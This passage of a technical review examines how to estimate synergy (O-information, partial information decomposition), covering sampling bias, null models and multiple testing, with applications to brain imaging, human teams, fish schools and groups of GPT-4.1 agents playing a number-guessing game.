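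The result for trees applies only when the analyst measures every variable in the tree. The scheduling program and its three agents form a tree. If the analyst includes the program's full plan for each round, the O-information is +1 bit, as the theorem requires, but for the agents alone it is −1 bit. Failing to record a prompt could therefore change the sign of the O-information.

A strict hierarchy, in which each agent's output depends on one superior's message, is also a tree. It could coordinate closely to carry out a plan without ever having negative O-information. The same is true of a pipeline in which each agent revises the previous agent's draft. A search for synergistic groups would miss either organisation as a whole, although people might well regard either as a single actor.

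### Synergy in random systems

How much we learn from finding a synergistic group also depends on how common such groups are. Liardi and colleagues mapped all possible correlation tables for three Gaussian variables and found that about 63 per cent, by volume, have negative O-information. These include every antibalanced table and some balanced ones. For example, a table with correlations of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 is balanced because all three are positive, but its O-information is −0.02 bits.

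The share was lower for three spins with random pairwise interactions. With interaction strengths between −1 and 1, 45 per cent of the systems were synergistic and 55 per cent were redundant.

For larger systems, synergy becomes the norm. Liardi and colleagues proved that the average O-information falls without limit as the number of variables increases, both for random Gaussian systems and for random systems of one-bit variables. In their simulations, the share of systems with negative values approached 100 per cent, in line with the eight-variable result mentioned earlier. Their formulas give these averages, with every joint distribution of the one-bit variables equally likely:

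| Number of variables | Average for one-bit variables, in bits | Lowest possible for one-bit variables | Average for Gaussian variables, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.05 | −1 | −0.56 |
| 8 | −1.04 | −6 | −6.83 |
| 20 | −4.35 | −18 | −31.1 |

The averages for one-bit variables are well above the lowest possible values. In a population like this, a negative value for a group of eight agents would be almost uninformative, but a value close to −6 would still be remarkable.

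These figures depend heavily on how the random systems are drawn. The Gaussian averages come from a sampling method that often produces strong correlations. If correlations were very weak, Caprioglio and colleagues' approximation suggests that the sign of the product would determine whether a trio is synergistic, and only about half of random trios would be.

Liardi and colleagues caution that real systems may also differ from random ones. For example, biological evolution may favour redundancy because it protects organisms against errors. Other processes push systems towards critical points, where synergy tends to be higher.

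Populations of AI agents could have a smaller or larger proportion of synergistic groups than random systems, since using copies of one model favours redundancy and combining the work of specialists favours synergy. Researchers would therefore have to measure this proportion rather than infer it from the figures for random systems.

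## Sampling error, null models and the number of groups tested

Measuring how common synergy is among AI agents requires estimating entropies from a limited number of rounds. These estimates tend to be too low, and for unrelated agents the errors combine to make the O-information negative, which falsely indicates synergy. Searching through many groups adds more false findings, because some will look exceptional by chance.

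### Why unrelated agents look synergistic

The simplest way to estimate an entropy is to count how often each outcome occurs and put the frequencies into the entropy formula. For two tosses of a fair coin, the estimate is 0 bits if the tosses match and 1 bit if they differ. Each case is equally likely, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits, although the true entropy is 1 bit. With ten tosses, the average rises to 0.92 bits. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, explain that chance variation makes observed frequencies less even than the true probabilities, which lowers the estimated entropy.

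If there are m possible outcomes and each occurs many times in N observations, the entropy estimate is too low by about (m − 1)/(2N) nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The error is largest for the joint entropy of a whole group because the group has the most possible outcomes. Eight one-bit agents, for example, have 256 joint outcomes, compared with two for a single agent.

The effect on the O-information follows from writing it with entropies only:

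Ω = (n − 2)H(X) + Σ H(Xᵢ) − Σ H(X₋ᵢ)

For n independent fair bits, the true value is zero. Replacing each entropy with its error gives the bias:

Bias = −[(n − 2)(2ⁿ − 1) + n − n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)] / (2N) nats

The middle columns of this table show each contribution as a multiple of 1/(2N) nats.

| Agents | Whole group | Single agents | Groups missing one agent | Total | Bias in bits with 1,000 observations |
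|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −7 | −3 | +9 | −1 | −0.0007 |
| 5 | −93 | −5 | +75 | −23 | −0.017 |
| 8 | −1,530 | −8 | +1,016 | −522 | −0.38 |

The bias is trivial for three one-bit agents but grows quickly with group size. For eight agents, it is more than a third of the average of −1.04 bits for random systems of that size. A search that compares groups of different sizes would therefore favour large ones.

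Giving each agent more options also increases the bias. For three independent agents with K equally likely options each, the formula simplifies to −(K − 1)³/(2N) nats, so ten options produce 729 times as much bias as two.

PID has a similar problem because estimates of mutual information are usually too high. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) gives the excess as (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2N) nats for variables with r and s possible values and N samples. One of Riedl's tests measures how well two agents' current outputs predict their next outputs. Each output is sorted into two bins, so the pair has four possible states in each round and the excess is about 9/(2N) nats. If the agents are independent and redundancy is defined by minimum mutual information, slightly more than half of that excess appears as synergy.

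### How many observations a trio needs

Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in O-Information Estimation*, measured the bias in simulated trios of variables with known O-information, where each variable took one of K values. The three variables were either copies of one another, independent, or related so that one was the sum of the other two modulo K, which is parity when K = 2. The researchers varied K from 2 to 50 and the number of observations from 500 to 20,000, and ran 30 trials of each combination.

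Independent trios had the largest bias when N was between K² and K³, enough data to cover the possible pairs of values but not the possible triples. With 50 values and 10,000 observations, the average estimate was −3.11 bits, closer to the limit of −5.64 than to the true value of zero. Below K² observations the bias shrank, but only because errors in the pair entropies cancelled more of the error in the joint entropy. Fully synergistic trios had the opposite bias and looked less synergistic than they were, so short records make them harder to tell apart from unrelated trios.

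Gehlen and colleagues also analysed health data on 1,684 people from the Young Finns Study. They sorted each of 374 variables into ten bins and scored all 8.6 million trios. Simulated independent trios of the same size averaged −0.377 bits, and the distribution of real scores peaked at almost exactly that value. Most of the apparently synergistic trios were therefore probably independent, although exact cancellation of synergy and redundancy would give the same score.

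Eighteen of the 20 most synergistic trios contained ratios, such as a ratio of two blood fats alongside measurements of those fats. Their synergy was real but came from arithmetic, as the aggregator's did in the previous section.

In *Cross-order induced behaviors in contagion dynamics on higher-order networks*, Danovski, Meloni and Starnini (2026) needed about 10,000 observations to see clear patterns even for three variables. Bias alone cannot explain why they needed so many, because each simulated node had only two states. The differences they were looking for were probably small compared with random variation. By contrast, some of Riedl's checks use only the first 10 or 15 rounds of a game.

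### Remedies and their assumptions

The easiest remedy is to record less detail, but coarse bins can hide how the agents' choices depend on one another. Suppose three agents each choose a number from 0 to 3, and the third always chooses the sum of the other two, minus 4 if the sum is above 3. If the first two choose at random, the O-information is −2 bits. If the analyst records only whether each number is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3), the O-information is −0.19 bits. Recording only whether each number is odd or even would give −1 bit. Riedl used two bins, low and high, and checked the results with three bins.

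The Miller–Madow correction adds the expected error, (m − 1)/(2N) nats, back to each entropy. It assumes that every possible outcome occurs many times. Gehlen and colleagues tested only this correction, and it partly helped with independent trios when N was well above K². In the simulations that matched the health data, it moved the average from −0.377 to −0.142 bits. With too few observations, it could make the estimates worse. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the correction produced a mutual information of −3.169 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative.

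Ince and colleagues describe two alternatives. Extrapolation recalculates a measure on halves and quarters of the data, then estimates what it would be with unlimited data. The Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek method starts by treating all values of the entropy as equally likely, then updates that assumption using the data. It was especially effective on simulated neurons, but it relies on repeated outcomes, which are rare when the data are very sparse.

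Riedl instead added half a count to every possible outcome, a method called Jeffreys' prior. This makes the frequencies more even, which reduces false synergy but also weakens real synergy. If a parity trio produces each of its four patterns three times in twelve rounds, adding half a count to all eight conceivable patterns changes the O-information from −1 to −0.46 bits.

The fast search software described earlier uses a Gaussian copula method, which needs much less data because it assumes a bell curve and so estimates only pairwise correlations. Eight agents have 28 pairwise correlations, while their full joint distribution has 255 independent probabilities if each agent has one bit. But the same assumption makes the method miss parity rules.

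Nearest-neighbour methods measure how closely observations cluster, so they need neither bins nor the bell-curve assumption, but they are also biased. *A Poisson Transition and Bias Law for KSG Mutual-Information Estimation* (2026) reports tests in which a Gaussian estimator that used the known form of the data had smaller errors than a nearest-neighbour estimator, even after the latter was corrected for bias.

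In *SΩI*, Bounoua, Franzese and Michiardi (2024) used a neural network to estimate the O-information of continuous variables. They trained it to remove added noise from all the variables together, from each variable alone, and from each variable when the others are free of noise. The differences between these reconstructions give TC and DTC. They tested the method on systems of up to ten variables with redundant, synergistic and mixed subgroups. It was more accurate than four alternatives built from other neural estimators, which did poorly on synergy.

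However, each experiment used 100,000 samples for training and 10,000 more for the estimate. The main benchmarks were also Gaussian, so covariances alone would have been enough to calculate the right answer. These results do not show that the method would find a parity rule among agents that make discrete choices, let alone from a short record.

*An Approximation Scheme for Multivariate Information based on Partial Information Decomposition* (Takimoto, 2020) reduces the amount of data needed by leaving out information that only large sets of sources provide together. This works when such synergy is small, so the method is poorly suited to searching for synergy in large groups.

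Ince and colleagues consider bias correction essential for comparing amounts of information between experiments, but it adds random variation. For testing only whether a dependence exists, uncorrected estimates are more powerful, provided the analyst compares them with null data that have the same bias.

### What each null model destroys

A null model shows what values to expect when the effect is absent. Gehlen and colleagues recommend simulating independent variables with the same number of observations and bins. An analyst can also rearrange the real data, but what a significant result means then depends on what the rearrangement destroys.

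| Null model | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle rounds separately for each agent | How often each agent gives each output | Each agent's habits over time, and alignment between agents |
| Shuffle identities within each round | The outputs that occur in each round | Which agent gave which output |
| Shift each agent's record by a different number of rounds | Each agent's own sequence | Alignment between agents |
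| Shuffle blocks of rounds separately for each agent | The order within each block | Alignment between agents, and habits that last longer than a block |
| Generate matched random systems | The total information about a target | The particular division into atoms |

Riedl used identity shuffles and time shifts. As a further check, Riedl removed trends over time and shuffled blocks of two rounds.

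An identity shuffle tests whether agents keep distinct roles. It cannot detect the parity group, because swapping outputs between agents leaves the number of 1s even. The shuffled data still have an O-information of −1 bit.

Shuffling single rounds gives misleading results when agents have habits. Suppose three unrelated agents each repeat their own last bit 90 per cent of the time. Successive rounds then provide partly the same evidence, so 1,000 rounds are only as informative about a parity rule as about 320 independent ones. A test that shuffles single rounds ignores this and, at the 5 per cent level, would wrongly report a parity rule or its opposite about 27 per cent of the time. Time shifts avoid this error because they preserve each agent's habits.

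Time-shift tests can fail if agents change at the same moments. Suppose a task has four phases of 100 rounds, and at the start of each phase three agents independently choose a random bit and keep it for the whole phase. By luck, they output 000, 011, 101 and 110 in the four phases, so the O-information is −1 bit. If the end of each record wraps round to the start, there are 160,000 ways to shift two records relative to the third. Only eight give a value this low, so the test puts the probability of getting such a value by chance at 1 in 20,000. The actual probability is 3 in 256, because each agent made only four choices.

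Shuffling blocks of 100 rounds would solve the problem, since 22 per cent of the shuffles would score just as low. Blocks of two rounds would be too short, because the blocks must be at least as long as the longest-lasting patterns in the agents' behaviour. A short record may contain too few blocks of that length for a useful test.

Agents that share a trend can also pass a time-shift test. If several agents gradually change their outputs in response to the same feedback, shifting their records breaks the alignment of their trends, so the real data look more coordinated than the null data. Subtracting the average trend helps only if the trend affects all the agents in the same way.

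Time shifts and block shuffles also destroy the dependence between pairs of agents, so pairwise dependence alone can produce a significant result. The pairwise maximum-entropy model from the previous section is a stricter null model because it preserves that dependence.

Comparing a group with random systems that have the same total information tests whether its synergy is unusually high for that total. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2024) shows why this comparison is needed, using an example in which the target is a weighted sum of two correlated sources plus noise. With little noise, the minimum mutual information measure gives 1.12 bits of synergy and 0.88 bits of redundancy. With 100 times the noise variance, it gives 0.03 bits of synergy and 0.07 bits of redundancy. Redundancy then exceeds synergy, even though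 the sources determine the target in the same way. Dividing each atom by the total information does not prevent this reversal.

Their method generates many random systems with the same total information as the real one and ranks the observed synergy against the synergy in those systems. The rank depends on how the analyst draws the random systems. The method also takes the measured total as given, so it cannot show whether that total comes from coordination, a common trend or sampling error.

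### Testing many groups at once

Even with a perfect null model, each test has some chance of a false positive. If ten agents were all unrelated, testing every group of three or more at the 5 per cent level would produce about 48 false positives among the 968 groups. A population of 1,200 unrelated agents contains 287,280,400 trios, and testing them all at the same level would produce about 14 million false positives.

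The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5 per cent. But for 1,200 agents, the analyst would need at least 5.7 billion shuffles of every trio to reach the corrected threshold. Gehlen and colleagues avoided shuffling tests for their 8.6 million trios because of the amount of computation required.

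False-discovery control allows some errors but limits their average share of the findings. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which uses each group's p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme under the null model:

1. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply each rank by the acceptable share of false findings, such as 5 per cent, and divide by the number of tests.
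3. Find the largest rank whose p-value is no greater than this threshold.
4. Report that group and every group with a smaller p-value.

With 968 groups, for example, the analyst could report 40 if the fortieth-smallest p-value were no greater than 40 × 0.05/968, or about 0.002. On average, at most about two in 40 findings would be false.

The procedure works for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, but overlapping groups share data. Each of the ten agents belongs to 502 of the 968 groups, so unusual data from one agent can affect more than half the tests. If three unrelated agents follow a parity rule by chance, the 127 larger groups that contain them will also tend to look synergistic. False findings therefore cluster, with few in most records and perhaps more than a hundred in others. The 5 per cent limit is an average over many records, so the share of false findings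 in a single record could be much higher.

A stricter version, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, is valid for any dependence between tests. It divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. The divisor is about 7.5 for 968 groups and about 20 for all trios of 1,200 agents.

Neither version removes signals that are by-products of real rules. Danovski and colleagues found signals both in groups that contained a true group interaction and in groups that were only part of one. The members of these groups really are dependent, so a test is correct to reject independence. To find the right group size, they recommend a measure that subtracts the information a group's most informative subgroup provides from the information the whole group provides. This measure gave its strongest signal for groups of the right size. If synergy is as common among agents as in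 the random systems of the previous section, false-discovery control will exclude few groups.

Riedl reduces the number of tests by taking the median score over all pairs or trios in a population. This gives one result per population, but it does not identify the groups responsible and can miss a few strongly synergistic ones. Riedl then combines the p-values from separate populations with Fisher's method, which can detect a weak effect that recurs. For example, ten independent populations with p-values of 0.15 each give a combined p-value of about 0.009. Fisher's method requires independent tests. Riedl's simulated populations are independent because they share no state, but overlapping trios within one population would not be.

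An analyst who needs to name particular groups can search one part of the data and test the best candidates on another. Testing 20 candidates requires a correction for only 20 tests, however many groups the search covered. But each part has fewer observations, and a habit or trend that continues from one part into the other could make the same false group appear in both. Separate runs of the same agents would be safer than two halves of one record.

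## Recordings of brains, people and animals

A search of human brain data found thousands of overlapping synergistic groups, producing one of the most detailed maps of such groups in real data. Researchers who study human teams and fish schools have mostly started with a known group instead and measured how strongly its members depend on one another.

### Synergistic groups in the cortex

*Multivariate information theory uncovers synergistic subsystems of the human cerebral cortex* (Varley, Pope and colleagues, 2023) uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the rise in blood oxygen that follows nerve cell activity. The main dataset came from 95 people in the Human Connectome Project, who each rested in a scanner four times, for about 14 minutes each time. The researchers checked their results on a second dataset of 50 people, each scanned once for seven minutes. They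 divided the cortex into the same 200 regions in both datasets.

They joined all the scans in each dataset end to end, calculated one table of correlations between regions, and computed every O-information value from it, assuming the data were normally distributed. The main dataset has 418,000 time points, so sampling error should be small for a group of ten regions. But the table pools data from 95 brains, so a group found in it may not exist in any one person.

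The cortex as a whole was strongly redundant, with an O-information of 114 bits in the main dataset and 67 bits in the second. Smaller groups were sometimes synergistic, but less often as group size increased. Among random groups of ten regions, only 0.41 per cent had negative O-information, which still amounts to about 92 trillion groups. Nearly all large groups were synergistic in the random systems that Liardi and colleagues simulated, so negative O-information is much more informative in this brain data.

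To find the most synergistic groups, Varley and colleagues ran simulated annealing 5,000 times for each group size from 3 to 30 regions. They found synergistic groups of up to 24 regions in the main dataset and 27 in the second, and synergy was strongest in groups of about ten. They then removed each region in turn to see whether it had contributed to the group's synergy.

| Regions in the group | Groups in which every region contributed |
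|---|---|
| 4 | 99.08% |
| 6 | 92.92% |
| 8 | 84.14% |
| 10 | 64.04% |
| 15 | 0.04% |
| More than 15 | None |

Most of the larger groups thus had a synergistic core plus regions that added nothing or made the group more redundant. Like the earlier comparison with subgroups, the test cannot distinguish one group of ten from two unrelated groups of five. Varley and colleagues call the test a null model, but it doesn't show what scores a search would find among unrelated signals.

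The groups overlapped heavily. For groups of ten, the 5,000 runs on the main dataset returned 4,021 different groups, so each region belonged to about 200 of them on average. In a separate sample of 100,000 random synergistic groups of ten, every region appeared at least once and several appeared more than 10,000 times, over twice the average. When the researchers sorted samples of these groups by shared members, they usually found 9 to 11 clusters. Some regions carry nearly the same signal, and swapping one for another would barely change a group's score, so the thousands of groups may be variants of a much smaller number.

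### What pairwise maps missed

Neuroscientists often divide the cortex into seven functional systems, such as the visual system and the frontoparietal system, which supports planning and other complex tasks. Regions in the same system tend to have correlated signals, so the division mainly reflects redundancy. Varley and colleagues found no synergistic group within a single system. Groups spanning six or seven systems were most likely to be synergistic. The frontoparietal system was over-represented among the best groups of ten in both datasets, while the visual system and the default mode network were over-represented only in the main dataset.

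Two regions with a strong positive or negative correlation rarely belonged to the same synergistic group. A weak link on a pairwise map could therefore mean either that two regions are unrelated or that they belong to a strongly synergistic group. Varley and colleagues call the synergistic groups a "shadow structure" that pairwise analysis cannot detect.

This is true of a map that shows only strong links, but not of the full table of correlations, which the researchers used to calculate every score. Caprioglio and colleagues expect their rule about the signs of correlations to lead to faster searches of such tables.

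Before calculating the correlations, Varley and colleagues removed the signal common to the whole brain, which may also have affected the result. They argue that removing it reveals synergy that shared activity would otherwise hide. When they added a slow common signal back, the search could no longer recover the most synergistic groups.

But removing a common signal can also create synergy. Suppose the brain had seven unrelated systems of equal size, each with its own signal, and every region added noise with a quarter of that signal's variance. A group with one region from each system would have an O-information of zero. Subtracting the average of all the regions from each region forces the seven system signals to add up to zero, so any six determine the seventh. The group's O-information then falls to −0.57 bits, although the systems are still unrelated. Leaving one system out of the group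 gives only −0.20 bits, so synergy appears strongest in groups that span all seven, much as it did in the real data. Real brain systems do influence one another, and this calculation does not show how much of the observed synergy came from the subtraction. Repeating the search on simulated unrelated systems, prepared in the same way, would give a better estimate.

Blood flow is another possible shared cause. Varley and colleagues acknowledge that fMRI makes it hard to separate neural computation from the behaviour of blood vessels, and suggest repeating the work with electrical recordings.

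### Later brain studies

Santoro, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Charting higher-order models of brain function beyond pairwise interactions*, compared ten higher-order measures in 100 people, using 116 regions. Three of the measures detect synergy, including one based on the O-information of trios. All three tended to be high where pairwise correlation was low, and the two not based on O-information also gave more weight to links between systems and to the frontoparietal and default mode systems. This broadly agrees with the earlier result. But the recordings also came from the Human Connectome Project, so many of the participants were probably the same. The agreement suggests that the pattern does not depend on one measure, but it is weaker evidence that the pattern would hold in other people. Santoro and colleagues also converted the trio scores into values for pairs and single regions,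 so they did not test the groups of ten.

*Localizing synergies of hidden factors across complex systems* (Ontivero-Ortega, Mijatovic and colleagues, 2025) used a different dataset of 121 people and 268 regions, and did not remove the whole-brain signal. It summarised the activity with 20 statistical factors, discarded three that followed trends common to the data, and calculated the O-information of each region together with the remaining 17 factors. Synergy was again highest in the frontoparietal and default mode systems. But a region scores as synergistic whenever it depends on more than one factor, and the formula cannot give a positive value. The result indicates where the brain combines signals, but it cannot show that synergy outweighs redundancy or identify groups of regions.

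Both of these studies average over time. Pope, Varley and colleagues (2025), in *Time-varying synergy/redundancy dominance in the human cerebral cortex*, went back to the 95-person dataset and used local O-information to find the most synergistic trio at each of the 418,000 time points. Only 8,112 of the 1.3 million possible trios were ever the most synergistic. Within each person, the most synergistic trio repeatedly came from a few sets of similar trios, and these sets were similar enough across people for the researchers to sort them into three shared states.

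This is the most direct evidence here that synergistic groups recur across individuals. But Pope and colleagues judged every moment against one distribution estimated from everyone's data. They also found that groups with high average redundancy tend to have the most extreme moments in both directions, so the same strongly correlated trios would probably rank first in anyone's scan. Estimating the distribution separately for each person would be a stricter test, and 4,400 time points per person should be enough for trios.

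The finding about extreme moments also means that a search based on averages can miss synergistic groups. A trio can be redundant on average and still be the most synergistic one at a particular moment.

### Teams, editors and fish

Brain regions are not agents, but researchers have applied related measures to collectives whose members are. Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, used integrated information, or phi, which neuroscientists developed as a measure of consciousness. It compares how well a group's current state predicts its later state with how well two parts of the group predict their own:

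φ = I(Xₜ₋τ; Xₜ) − [I(Aₜ₋τ; Aₜ) + I(Bₜ₋τ; Bₜ)]

Xₜ is the state of the whole group at time t, A and B are the two parts, and τ is the delay. The analyst uses the division that makes the parts as independent as possible. If one member neither influences the others nor responds to them, separating it gives a phi of zero. O-information, by contrast, stays the same when such a member joins a synergistic group.

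In three studies, Engel and Malone decided in advance who belonged to each group. Integrated information theory itself would have required them to search for the members, using a rule that also forbids overlapping units.

| Collective | Sample | When a member counted as active | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-person teams | 68 teams | While speaking or sending a chat message | Teams with higher phi did better on a range of tasks |
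| Wikipedia editors | 999 articles | When making an edit | Phi was higher for better articles |
| Computers on the Internet | 100 machines per sample, over six years | When sending data | Phi rose over time |

The teams solved puzzles, brainstormed and memorised images, and the researchers combined the teams' results into a collective intelligence score. The score's correlation with phi was 0.37, so phi accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in scores. Without one borderline outlier, the correlation was 0.29 and phi accounted for about 8 per cent.

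Phi was based only on who was active and when, not on what anyone said, and it can miss obvious coordination. If four people send chat messages in strict rotation, an observer can predict from each message exactly who will write next, yet no division of the team gives a positive phi. Separating one person from the other three gives −0.12 bits, because an observer could work out the whole rotation from the trio's record alone.

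Engel and Malone measured phi for Wikipedia editors in the 60 days before an article reached its current quality level. Phi was still associated with quality after they controlled for the number of editors and the number of edits per editor. For these larger groups they had to use an approximate version of phi, which gave no value or an impossible one in 19.5 per cent of cases for Wikipedia and 67 per cent for the Internet samples. When this happened, they dropped the 5 per cent of members whose activity varied least and tried again until they got a valid result. This is a reasonable way to score a whole group, because such members have little effect on phi. It would be a poor way to decide who belongs to a group, because a member who is nearly always active or nearly always silent could be removed for technical reasons.

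The associations also do not show that integration improves performance, because capable people might both interact in more complex ways and produce better work. Engel and Malone accept that simpler measures, such as how evenly members take part, might predict performance equally well.

Niizato, Sakamoto and colleagues applied integrated information theory to schools of fish in *Finding continuity and discontinuity in fish schools via integrated information theory* (2020). Their follow-up on the ayu, a small Japanese fish, *Four-Types of IIT-Induced Group Integrity of Plecoglossus altivelis* (2020), describes a break between schools of three and schools of four that other measures did not show. If the break is real, adding one member can change how a collective is integrated as well as its size. But four is also the smallest number that can split into two pairs, so part of the break could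 come from the way phi divides a group. The comparison also takes each school as given, so it does not test whether phi could pick out a school's members from a larger shoal.

### Checking groups without a list of true ones

Robiglio and colleagues knew which trios in their simulations had a group rule and could count how many the search got right. No such list exists for the cortex, so nobody can calculate what share of the 4,021 groups are real.

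The brain's physical wiring is a poor substitute, as Santoro and colleagues found only weak correlations, some positive and some negative, between the wiring and the synergy measures. The groups could still be real, since regions can depend on each other without a direct connection. The seven functional systems are no better as a standard, because they group regions by redundancy, which a search for synergy tries to avoid.

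In the study by Varley and colleagues, the regions that appeared most often in the best groups of ten were similar in the two datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.52. This agreement is only a partial check because it compares how often single regions appeared. Two searches could agree on the regions and still combine them into different groups.

The measures can also be tested on whether they predict something outside the recordings. Santoro and colleagues report that higher-order measures were better than pairwise correlations at recognising the same person in different scans, but pairwise correlations remained competitive at identifying which task a person was doing. Those higher-order measures included redundancy and network geometry as well as synergy, so their success does not confirm particular synergistic groups. Pope and colleagues cite studies that link synergy to Alzheimer's disease,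 recovery from stroke and infants' later cognitive development. These links suggest that synergy is relevant to how brains work, although a third factor could explain them.

Experiments that change a group can give stronger evidence than correlations. Pope and colleagues cite one in which ultrasound applied through the skull altered both synergistic and redundant interactions. To show that a particular group functions together, researchers would also need to disrupt that group and find that performance drops more than when they disrupt the same number of regions elsewhere.

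## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

Language-model agents are easier to experiment on than brains because a researcher can run the same kind of group hundreds of times and change a single instruction. Riedl ran 600 groups of ten agents this way and found weak but widespread signs of synergy, but the signs were weakest in the groups whose members' behaviour was most closely tied to the shared outcome. Riedl did not search for smaller groups within the ten.

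### The guessing game

In each round of Riedl's game, every agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents then learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They know they belong to a group, but not how large it is or what the others guessed.

A single agent could find a hidden number by halving the range each time. If ten agents all do this in the same way and the sum of their guesses must match the target, they usually fail, because ten equal guesses always add up to a multiple of ten. With a target of 74, each agent might guess 25, then 12, 6 and 9, then get stuck switching between 7 (a total of 70) and 8 (a total of 80). They could reach 74 if four of them guessed 8 and six guessed 7, but no agent can see what the others are doing.

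Roberts and Goldstone (2011), in *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, introduced the game and tested it on 18 groups of 2 to 17 people. When the only feedback was "too high" or "too low", groups of two or three needed an average of 6.8 rounds, and groups of ten or more needed 12. Large groups finished sooner when their members differed more in how strongly they reacted to feedback. Goldstone, Andrade-Lotero and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Specialized Roles Within Groups*, suggest that specialized roles emerge when people complement what they expect others to do.

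But expectations about others may not be necessary. Roberts and Goldstone also simulated agents that each chose a random step size, kept it while the feedback stayed the same, and reduced it when the feedback changed direction. Groups of these agents needed 10.3 rounds on average, compared with 10.5 for the human groups. In large human groups, the differences between members grew significantly with practice only in games where the feedback gave the size of the error. Riedl's agents never received that information.

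### Three sets of instructions

Riedl first ran 7,150 games with GPT-4.1 agents in groups of 3 to 15. Each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent. For the main experiment, Riedl used groups of ten, which seemed to find the game hardest, and ran 200 groups under each of three conditions:

- **Plain:** the prompt told agents to guess the midpoint of the remaining range and to follow the feedback.
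- **Persona:** each agent also received a short biography from a set of 20, such as that of a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who mentors young refugees.
- **Theory of mind:** agents received a biography and an instruction to think about what others might guess, consider what roles they might be playing, and adjust their own guess to complement the group.

The theory-of-mind prompt contains a direct request for complementary roles, so any that appear show that agents can follow the instruction, not that they divide the work spontaneously. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

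### Pairs, trios and the group error

Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each agent's guess. With a target of 74, each share was 7.4, so a guess of 8 became +0.6. The sum of these values is the group error. Riedl then classed each agent's values and the group error as low or high and measured how well one round predicted the next.

The pairwise synergy test applies PID to each of the 45 pairs of agents, with the two agents' current outputs as the sources and their next outputs together as the target. The group's score is the median over all pairs. The group-error test uses the causal-emergence criterion, Ψ, with the group error as the signal, so it subtracts the ten agents' separate predictions.

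Two further measures concern trios. If V′ is the next group error, then

- I₃ = I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ; V′)
- G₃ = I₃ − the largest of I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ; V′), I(Xᵢ, Xₖ; V′) and I(Xⱼ, Xₖ; V′)

I₃ is the information that three agents together give about the next error, and G₃ is how much of it goes beyond what the best pair gives. If the three outputs are independent fair bits and the next error is high exactly when their sum is odd, both measures are 1 bit. If one agent's output alone determines the error, I₃ is still 1 bit but G₃ is 0. A high I₃ therefore shows that the agents' behaviour is related to the outcome, whether or not there is synergy. G₃ is a better guide to synergy, but it can also be positive when the third agent only adds unique information. Riedl again used medians, taken over all 120 trios.

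Short games bias these scores. With 20 observations, the bias formula for mutual information implies that ten unrelated agents would average about 0.25 bits on I₃ and −0.32 bits on the group-error test. Riedl corrected for this by subtracting the median score of shuffled data. A group's corrected score is positive if it scored higher than the median of its shuffled versions, even if its original score was negative.

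The interpretation of the comparison depends on how the record is shuffled. Riedl's appendix describes cutting the record into two-round blocks and rearranging them, keeping all ten agents' outputs together. This keeps outputs from the same round aligned but breaks about half of the steps between consecutive rounds, including those that reflect an agent's own habits. Two unrelated agents that each repeat their last output 90 per cent of the time would have 0.53 bits of synergy by Riedl's measure, but only 0.14 bits after the shuffle, so they would pass the test in a long enough record.

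Riedl also describes time shifts, which preserve habits, but reports the main group-error results against block shuffles. Riedl also subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that all follow the same binary search, but groups of these agents can rarely solve the game. Roberts and Goldstone's simulated agents would make a stronger baseline, because they have no model of one another and still solve the game about as quickly as people do.

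### Results for GPT-4.1

| Result | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that passed the pairwise test at 5% | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Group-error score above shuffled data | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| I₃ above shuffled data | p = 0.974 | p = 0.846 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| G₃ | Slightly positive (p = 0.026) | About zero | About zero |

On the group-error test, Fisher's method gave a combined p-value below 10⁻¹⁶ in every condition. Yet only 21 of the 600 individual groups (3.5 per cent) were significant at the 5 per cent level, fewer than the 30 expected by chance.

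These results are compatible because Fisher's method can detect a weak effect that recurs across groups, even when few groups pass individually. The data suggest a slight shift in many groups rather than strong synergy in a few. A shuffle that breaks agents' habits could produce such a shift without coordination. Removing linear trends reduced the median corrected score from 0.187 to 0.073, and more than a quarter of the groups then scored below their shuffled data. When Riedl limited the analysis to the first ten rounds, only the theory-of-mind condition still passed (p = 0.028).

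In the plain condition, the group-error result may not reflect synergy. Riedl and Rosas advise that if individual agents provide almost no predictive information, a positive score reflects the group signal rather than synergy. That may be the case here, because trios gave no detectable information about the next error, and a single agent cannot give more than a trio that includes it. Binning adds to the problem because Riedl computes the error from exact guesses, which can retain detail lost when each agent's guesses are recorded only as low or high.

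The pairwise test gave stronger results for individual groups, and about 32 per cent of them passed overall. But the ranking of the conditions depended on the analysis. When Riedl used three bins and removed linear trends, the plain and persona conditions passed and the theory-of-mind condition did not (p = 0.991). With the simulated binary search subtracted, only the theory-of-mind condition passed (p = 0.025). Riedl prefers the second result because its baseline is stricter, and attributes the first to sparse data. That is reasonable, but a ranking that reverses when the correction changes is weak evidence for either order. Riedl and Rosas later wrote that theory-of-mind prompts shift coordination "toward synergy dominance", which is hard to reconcile with that condition's 18 per cent pass rate in the main test.

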